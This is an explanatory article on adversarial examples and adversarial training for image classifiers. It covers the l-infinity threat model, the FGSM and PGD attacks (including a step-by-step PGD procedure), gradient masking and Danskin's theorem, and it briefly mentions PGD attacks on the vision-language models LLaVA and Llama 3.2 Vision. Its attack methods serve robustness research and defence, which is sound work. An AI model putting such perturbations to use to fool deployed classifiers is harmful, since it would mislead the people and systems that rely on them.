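# Adversarial training of image classifiers under l-infinity perturbations, and its cost in accuracy

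## Images, small perturbations and the l-infinity ball

Adversarial training is a way of making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that very small, carefully computed changes to a picture's pixels can make such a network return a wrong label, although a person sees no difference. Adversarial training computes pictures altered in this way while the network is still learning and teaches it to label them correctly. The method has outlasted most other defences, but it usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures.

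In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye starts with a photograph of a cat that the network Inception v3 labels correctly. He picks an arbitrary target label, "guacamole", and runs a short program that changes each colour value by at most 2/255 of the range from dark to bright. After 100 small adjustments, the cat looks the same as before, but Inception v3 labels it guacamole with high probability. When the picture is rotated by 22.5 degrees, the network no longer labels it guacamole. Athalye then raises the limit to 8/255 and adjusts the picture to work at many angles at once. After 300 adjustments, Inception v3 labels the cat guacamole even when the picture is rotated by up to 45 degrees in either direction.

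The altered cat image is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed within a stated limit so that the model misclassifies it. The change is called the perturbation.

### Logits, loss and two gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The cat image has 299 × 299 pixels and three channels, so d is 268,203. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, so limits on perturbations are given as fractions of 255.

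The network has weights θ, the numbers that training sets. It turns x into one score per class, and these scores are its logits. The class with the largest logit is the answer. To read the logits as probabilities, one applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y:

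L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is 0.41 if the first of those three classes is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Athalye's program prints the loss measured against "guacamole" as it runs. This loss falls from 4.19 at the tenth step (a probability of 1.5%) to 0.58 at the twentieth (56%) and 0.009 at the hundredth (99%).

The loss depends on both the weights and the picture, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ: it holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attack does the opposite. It holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x, a list of d numbers that give, for each colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little. The same procedure, backpropagation, computes both. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*,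 set the two problems side by side:

training: minimise L(θ, x, y) over θ

attack: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

Here δ is the perturbation and Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Athalye's attack is a targeted variant, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the right one. The two attacks most important to this report both use this gradient to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, projecting the perturbation back onto Δ after each.

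### How large is a small perturbation?

Without a limit the problem is trivial, because an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of guacamole. The usual limits rest on a norm, a measure of the size of δ. Two are common:

l2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

l-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

The l2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around a picture is the set of all pictures in which no value differs from the original by more than ε. This ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, trimmed wherever a value would fall below 0 or rise above 1.

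In thousands of dimensions, a cube's corners lie much farther from its centre than its faces do, so tiny changes to many values can add up to a large l2 length. A perturbation that moves each of an image's d values by the full ε has l2 length ε√d. For a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and even half that radius, 4/255, allows a length of 6.09.

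A radius means little unless the norm is also known. For the 32 × 32 images, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses an l2 limit of 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker who changes each value by 8/255 can alter only 254 of the 3,072 values. The attacker could instead change a single value by half the full range, which the l-infinity ball forbids.

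### The datasets and their customary radii

This research often uses four datasets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, but 100 classes. ImageNet has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3 was trained on ImageNet, as was squeezenet, a smaller network. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) uses squeezenet for a similar demonstration, in which the network classifies an altered image of a golden retriever as a cabbage butterfly. The paper used existing demonstration code, and the only significant edit was to change the target class from "great white shark".

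Later work also attacks CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The last column of the table is ε√d.

| Pictures | Values per picture | Customary l-infinity radius | l2 length if every value moves by the full radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 (0.031) | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 (0.016) | 6.09 |
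| CLIP's inputs, at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1/255 to 4/255 | 1.52 to 6.09 |

The original argument for these numbers was based on how computers store images. A file with 8 bits per value discards any difference below 1/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should not react to a change so small that the sensor or the file would discard it. The l-infinity norm fits this condition because it applies the threshold to each value separately.

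This argument only justifies a radius below 1/255. Larger radii rest on the claim that a person still sees the same thing. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink, a classifier ought to handle changes within a range of width 0.5 (up to 0.25 either way). People can read digits changed this much without difficulty. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues kept 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and chose 4/255 for ImageNet.

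The claim about human eyes holds at these radii but fails at slightly larger ones. According to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), a CIFAR-10 image altered by 8/255 looks much like the original, while changes at 32/255 are obvious and in many cases alter what the image shows. Researchers once commonly tested ImageNet models at 16/255. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) objects to this practice, using a photograph of a bobsled in which an attack at 16/255 erased the kerb beside the sled and added faint images to the white background. If the ball contains images with a different correct label, a model that changes its answer may be right.

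Robustness to l-infinity perturbations stops being a meaningful goal at a radius of 0.5. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and so within 0.5 of the middle, which means an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all these grey pictures the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right for at most a tenth of them, whatever the training method. Mądry and colleagues pointed this out in response to an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. That accuracy was measured with FGSM alone, which had failed to find the grey picture.

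### Two kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Ideal robust accuracy is the share of test pictures x for which the model gives the correct label at x + δ for every δ in the ball. Since δ = 0 is in the ball, ideal robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly over balls of this kind is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A robust accuracy reported this way is therefore specific to the attack and radius used, and it is an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often well below the true value.

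A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 that had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Stronger attacks within the same ball lowered its accuracy further, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. When an evaluation uses several attacks, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. They also describe a measure that doesn't fix a radius, which is the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example.

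### What the attacker knows

These three attacks were white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker could use the model's weights and gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend allowing this much access with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but a model that withstands only those weaker attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

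In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks access to the target model and computes the adversarial example on a substitute. The example often fools the target too, even when the two models have different architectures and training data, but how often depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network using PGD with 7 steps. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attack used its own gradients, 64.2% when it used those of a second copy trained adversarially and independently, and 86.0% when it used those of a copy with ordinary training. The last figure is almost the clean accuracy, so anyone who tested only with that substitute would have thought the network nearly invulnerable.

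The use of these terms varies. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes papers for using "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to describe slightly different assumptions. It proposes that the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model.

### What the ball leaves out

Many changes that leave a picture recognisable fall outside the l-infinity ball. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees is hardly noticeable, but it switches pixels along sharp edges from dark to light, which makes the l-infinity distance very large. Blur can also change pixels in fine detail by large amounts. A sticker changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. The University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a set of lecture slides, includes other examples from outside the ball, such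 as a printed patch that hides its wearer from a person detector and a 3D-printed turtle that a network classifies as a rifle. Croce and colleagues also rank models on naturally occurring corruptions, but separately and by average accuracy, because no adversary is choosing the worst case.

Researchers used the ball anyway, largely because it is easy to work with. The l-infinity condition can be written in one line, whereas there is no formula for whether two images look the same to a person. If an attack moves an image outside the ball, clipping each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε brings it back. This takes little computation, which makes it practical to search the ball thousands of times during training. The exact condition also lets different laboratories compare results.

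Carlini and colleagues call this model of the attacker "highly limited" but still useful, because a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This would be certain if realistic attackers could do everything the l-infinity attacker can, but someone putting a sticker on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel by 8/255. The ball is therefore a rough model of real security threats. It is better suited to another purpose they mention, testing for rare failures. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

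There is little dispute that robustness inside the ball does not guarantee robustness to anything outside it. Croce and colleagues describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, still lists robustness to norm-bounded perturbations among the "toy" problems that remain largely unsolved.

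## 2013–2016: Adversarial examples and training on one-step attacks

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x and a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest perturbation r (in l2 length) that makes the network answer l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

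c|r| + L(θ, x + r, l)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pulls the network's answer towards l. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the researchers searched for a value at which the network only just gave the wrong answer. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needs many gradient computations per image.

The search succeeded on every picture they tried. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet network, classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 per pixel value, or about 1.7/255. Random noise did far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

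The perturbations also carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and computed adversarial examples for a network trained on one half. These examples fooled a network of a different size, trained on the same half, 26.2% of the time. They fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. This transfer was weak, but the search had stopped as soon as the original network misclassified the image. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. So the weakness could not be specific to one network's weights or one set of training images.

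Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are so improbable that they never appear in a test set, yet so densely distributed that there is one near every image.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite a year later. In their view networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the logit by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, the largest possible increase comes from moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

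δ = ε sign(w), which raises the logit by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

The l1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values. It grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than ε.

Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of size 0.01, and ε is 8/255. The sign attack shifts the logit by only 0.0003 per value, but the shifts all go in the same direction and add up to 0.96. With random signs, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is ε × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3072, about 55. In a two-class model, the sign attack would lower the probability of the correct class from 72% to 50%, while random signs would typically change it by about a third of a percentage point.

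Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tracked one network's logits as they moved an image further in the attack direction. The logits were nearly piecewise linear, and the misclassifications persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn similar weights will be vulnerable in similar directions. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified adversarial examples made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

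Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing. Extra pixels increase w·δ, but they increase w·x just as fast, so the perturbation's effect doesn't grow relative to the logit. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. At both sizes, fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of about 0.16 per pixel. They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel, and a person would also see the resulting image as between the two classes.

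Despite these objections, an aligned perturbation still changes the classifier's output √d times as much as a random one. But the objections do show that linearity and a large number of pixels are not enough to make a classifier fragile. The position of its decision boundary relative to the data also matters. Tanay and Griffin propose that the boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images barely vary, until it lies close to those images.

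### The fast gradient sign method

Whatever its standing as an explanation, the linear argument produced a very cheap attack. Close to x, the loss of any smooth network is roughly L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The reasoning for w then applies to g, and the best perturbation is ε sign(g). This is FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation. It finds the exact worst-case perturbation in the l-infinity ball for a two-class linear model and approximates it for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST at a radius of 0.25. A linear classifier trained to distinguish 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of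 the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

L-BFGS had been too slow to run inside a training loop, but FGSM was not. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the clean loss and the loss on the attacked picture:

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5 and did not try other values. Because the gradient comes from the current weights, the adversarial examples change as the network changes. After this training, the maxout network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size, plus or minus ε on each pixel, barely helped and left the error at 86.2%. Random noise is mostly harmless, as the worked example suggests, so a network learns little from it about the worst case.

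The 17.9% is an error rate under FGSM only.

### Many small steps, and ImageNet

A stronger attack came in 2016. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step with a small step size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

x₀ = x

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" (2016) introduced an attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps and clips the image back into the l-infinity ball after each one. The steps were 1/255 in size, and the paper's rule gives ten of them at a radius of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues later described this procedure as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD). A variant steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, so that on ImageNet a dog is misclassified as, for example, an aeroplane instead of a similar breed of dog. Many of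 the altered images still fooled the classifier after the researchers printed them and photographed the prints with a phone.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) then took adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 in each batch with adversarial versions that counted 0.3 times as much as clean images in the loss. They made the adversarial images with a single step towards the least likely label. They also drew a new perturbation radius for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed radius resisted only perturbations of that size.

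| Attack | Radius | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, towards the least likely label | 4/255 | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| One step, towards the least likely label | 16/255 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 4/255 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 16/255 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
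| Iterative, away from the correct label | 4/255 | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| Iterative, away from the correct label | 16/255 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained network was almost as accurate against one-step attacks as on clean images. The training barely helped against iterative attacks, and in the last two rows the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy significantly and did not make the network robust. They suspected that the task required much larger models. Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the following year.

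### How a network learns the attack instead of the task

FGSM produces only one perturbation for a given image, radius and set of weights, a pattern of +ε and −ε. It computes this pattern from the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so the pattern carries information about the label. A network trained on images perturbed this way can learn to predict the label from the perturbation.

Kurakin and colleagues observed this and named it label leaking. A network that they trained on FGSM images correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet pictures, but 88.7% of pictures that FGSM had altered by 8/255. The effect vanished when they used one-step attacks that do not use the correct label, so they targeted the least likely label in their main experiments. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. The MNIST network of 2014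 had leaked labels too, but only 79 in 10,000, too few for anyone to notice.

Removing the leak did not fix the weakness, as the table shows. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why. One-step training lowers the loss at a single point per image, found by following the gradient at x. Because that gradient depends on the weights, training can change which point is found. Training can therefore succeed either by lowering the loss throughout the ball, which is real robustness, or by bending the loss surface near x so that the gradient leads to a harmless point while dangerous points remain elsewhere in the ball. The training loss is equally low in both cases. An iterative attack can still reach the dangerous points because it takes a small step and computes a new gradient outside the bent region.

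Tramèr and colleagues found a sharp bend in the loss surface of the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. In an ordinary Inception v3, the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 would mean identical directions). In the adversarially trained network it was 0.02. The gradient's average size had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, but its direction had become less useful to an attacker. One-step perturbations computed on the trained network were weaker even against undefended networks, so the training had weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it. This is gradient masking, in which a defence makes adversarial examples harder to find with the gradient but does not remove them.

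They then showed how easily an attacker could get around the defense. At a radius of 16/256, the one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% on the trained network, compared with 22.0% on clean images. Perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4 raised the error rate to 36.3%. Moving each pixel by half the radius in a random direction before taking the gradient step raised it to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than one that followed the network's own gradient.

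They addressed this by generating some of the adversarial training examples on separate networks that stay fixed, so training cannot change their gradients. With examples from three fixed networks, the highest error under a set of transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the white-box attacks still succeeded.

One-step training can still work when the radius is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is often close to linear within a small enough radius, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. At larger radii, their FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD. Later researchers found ways to keep the loss close to linear during training, and *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports one-step training that produces networks robust to multi-step attacks.

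### Better on clean MNIST, worse on clean ImageNet

At first, adversarial training looked like a way to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues got a small MNIST network below 1.2% test error by mixing adversarial examples into its training. A network of the same size had 1.6% error with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers as well as the input images.

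Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed only the input images, and the maxout network's error on unperturbed images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits, which could be luck. A larger network gives better evidence, because its error fell from 1.14% without adversarial training to an average of 0.782% over five runs with it, about 36 fewer mistakes. Some of that gain may come from a new rule for when to stop training, which they introduced at the same time.

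On ImageNet, adversarial training instead lowered clean accuracy, which raised the question of a trade-off. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version of the network. The loss grew with the share of adversarial images. Clean accuracy was 78.3% with 4 adversarial images in each batch of 32, 77.6% with 16 and 76.3% with all 32. Going from 16 to 32 gave no meaningful extra resistance, even to the one-step attack.

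Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. A two-class linear model shows why this is plausible. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a constant term b, its worst-case loss in the ball is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

so training against the attack discourages large weights, much as weight decay does. A large MNIST network fits its training digits perfectly well and errs by overfitting, so a constraint helps. ImageNet networks of the time still got many of their training pictures wrong, and a further constraint could raise the training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test.

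It is uncertain how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues measured a clean error of 22.0% for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained Inception v3, and 19.6% and 19.8%, respectively, for a pair of larger networks. A network with 1.5% accuracy under an iterative attack was also not robust in the l-infinity ball. The 0.8-point loss came from training to resist one-step attacks, and it does not measure how much accuracy would be lost in resisting stronger ones.

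## 2017: Projected gradient descent and the min-max training problem

When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on iterative examples in 2016, it lost a good deal of clean accuracy and did not become robust. A year later Mądry and colleagues trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that did resist iterative attacks, using nearly the same attack on smaller pictures. They started from a formula for what training ought to achieve:

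minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over all pictures x and labels y that the classifier might be given, which in practice is the average over the training set. As before, Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, here the l-infinity ball.

The formula nests one problem inside another. The inner problem, which the attacker solves, is to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss on one picture while the weights are fixed. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize this maximum loss, averaged over the pictures. Mathematicians call the combination a min-max or saddle point problem, and similar formulations go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

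A low enough inner maximum guarantees that no attack within the ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. If the highest loss in the ball around an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct label a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no perturbation within it can change the network's answer. But this guarantee holds only if the true maximum is known, and an attack may find only a lower value.

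Earlier methods fit the same scheme but solve the inner problem more roughly. FGSM treats the loss as linear, and Tramèr and colleagues' training on examples from several networks searches the ball in a more varied way. Two earlier papers had posed a version of the min-max problem but solved the inner part with one-step attacks.

The formula also has no term for clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the unaltered picture half the weight in their loss, but here it is only one point in the ball. Its loss cannot exceed the worst loss in the ball, so lowering the worst loss eventually helps clean pictures too. But two sets of weights with the same worst-case loss score the same under the formula, even if one is more accurate on clean pictures.

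### Projected gradient descent

To solve the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD):

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips each value back into the ball, as in the 2016 attack. PGD differs from that attack mainly by starting at a random point in the ball instead of at the original picture.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly wrong, as Cevher (2023) points out in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL. The attack performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is equivalent to descent on the negative loss. It also uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every pixel value by the same α however steep the loss is. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it makes a suitable step size easier to pick.

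On the 0–255 scale, one round of adversarial training on a batch of pictures goes as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each colour value.
2. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and keep only the sign for each value.
3. Move each value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest value that is allowed.
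5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of attack steps is complete.
6. Hold the perturbed pictures fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights a little in the opposite direction.

The next batch then starts at step 1. The attack part follows *pgd_attack.py* from Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code. That program also clips to the valid range right after the random start.

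If a single colour value is 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the allowed range is 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts the value at 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 107. If the gradient is still positive, the second step moves it to 109, which is outside the range, so the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there while the gradient remains positive. When the gradient turns negative, the value moves down to 106, then 104. For a dark value of 3, the range would be −5 to 11, and step 5 would cut it to 0 to 11.

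The sign of the gradient for one pixel can change because it depends on the values of all the others. Brightening this pixel may raise the loss at first but lower it once the neighbouring pixels have changed. FGSM would move the value to 108 or 92 in a single step.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2, which can move a pixel value by up to 14 units, nearly the full width of the allowed range. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01. With seven attack steps, each weight update requires eight gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times the usual computation, which researchers later tried to reduce. Restarting the attack several times on each batch would require even more computation, and Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in it because each image gets a new random start every time it is used in training.

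Researchers still use PGD, including on models newer than the networks it was designed for. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, call it the standard benchmark attack and use it against LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 of the training procedure treats the perturbation as a constant, although the attack computed it from the current weights. This looks suspicious because the worst-case perturbation changes with the weights, so one would expect the gradient of the inner maximum to include a term for that change.

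A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows when it does not. Write φ(θ) for the inner maximum of one picture, the highest loss in the ball as a function of the weights. Suppose that the set of perturbations is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

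∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with δ* held fixed on the right-hand side. So one may find the worst perturbation, freeze it and compute the gradient as if the perturbed picture were an ordinary training picture.

A toy loss with one weight θ shows why the missing term vanishes. The loss is θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. When θ is 0.4, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.4, where the loss is 0.08. When θ rises to 0.41, the worst perturbation moves to 0.41 and the maximum loss rises to 0.08405. If δ had stayed at 0.4, the loss would still have risen to 0.084. The slope of the loss with respect to δ is zero at the maximum, so nearly all of the rise comes from the change in θ.

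Real training breaks three of the theorem's conditions. The first is that the loss must be smooth. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values. Both put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues respond that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should almost never land on one.

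PGD also does not find the exact maximum, because it stops after a few steps, near a point that may be only a local peak. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where that peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but the loss at a higher peak elsewhere in the ball may stay the same or even rise. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack falls well short of the maximum, and observes that people generally stop the attack early anyway. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack does not find the exact maximum, but defends the procedure on its results.

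The third condition is that only one perturbation reaches the maximum. A corollary in the 2017 paper's appendix wrongly states that the gradient at any maximiser, if it isn't zero, gives a direction in which to lower φ, even when several maximisers tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted it with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

Latorre's co-author Cevher gives a one-line example in his lectures. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The highest loss, φ, is then |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. Every δ is a maximiser there, since the loss is zero whatever δ is. If we pick δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so an update of any step size moves θ below zero and increases |θ|. The proof of the corollary showed that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, but the next step, that φ must therefore fall when they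 move the other way, is invalid because φ can rise in both directions at a kink.

With ties, Danskin's theorem still gives the slope of φ in a direction h, but it takes all the maximisers into account:

φ′(θ; h) = the largest value of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y) over all maximisers δ

When several perturbations maximise the loss, a training step lowers the worst loss to first order only if it lowers the loss at every one of them. Latorre and colleagues therefore built a training method that computes many maximisers and looks for a direction that improves on all of them. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training early on, for networks with smooth activations and without batch normalisation, a common rescaling of a layer's outputs. PGD training did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

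Danskin's theorem makes the update reasonable to try, but the main reason to trust it is that it works. Cevher remarks that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice, and in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both datasets.

### How good are the maxima that PGD finds?

The inner maximization problem looked intractable in theory. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima inside the l-infinity ball, and gradient ascent from a single starting point should get stuck at the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues investigated what these maxima were like.

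"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested PGD on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, the paper ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the surrounding l-infinity ball until the loss stopped rising, on both a standard network and an adversarially trained one. The final losses for each image and network were close together, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps.

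The runs reached several different local maxima of the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, which is an l2 distance of roughly 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

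Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find much better maxima than PGD does. They compared this to cryptography, where a system need only be secure against attackers with limited computing time. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack.

The experiment supports the conjecture only for the maxima that PGD can reach. Mądry and colleagues say that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist. If only one starting point in a million led to such a maximum, 100,000 runs would miss it about nine times in ten. All the runs also used the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different attacks would be. The sample was also small, at ten images.

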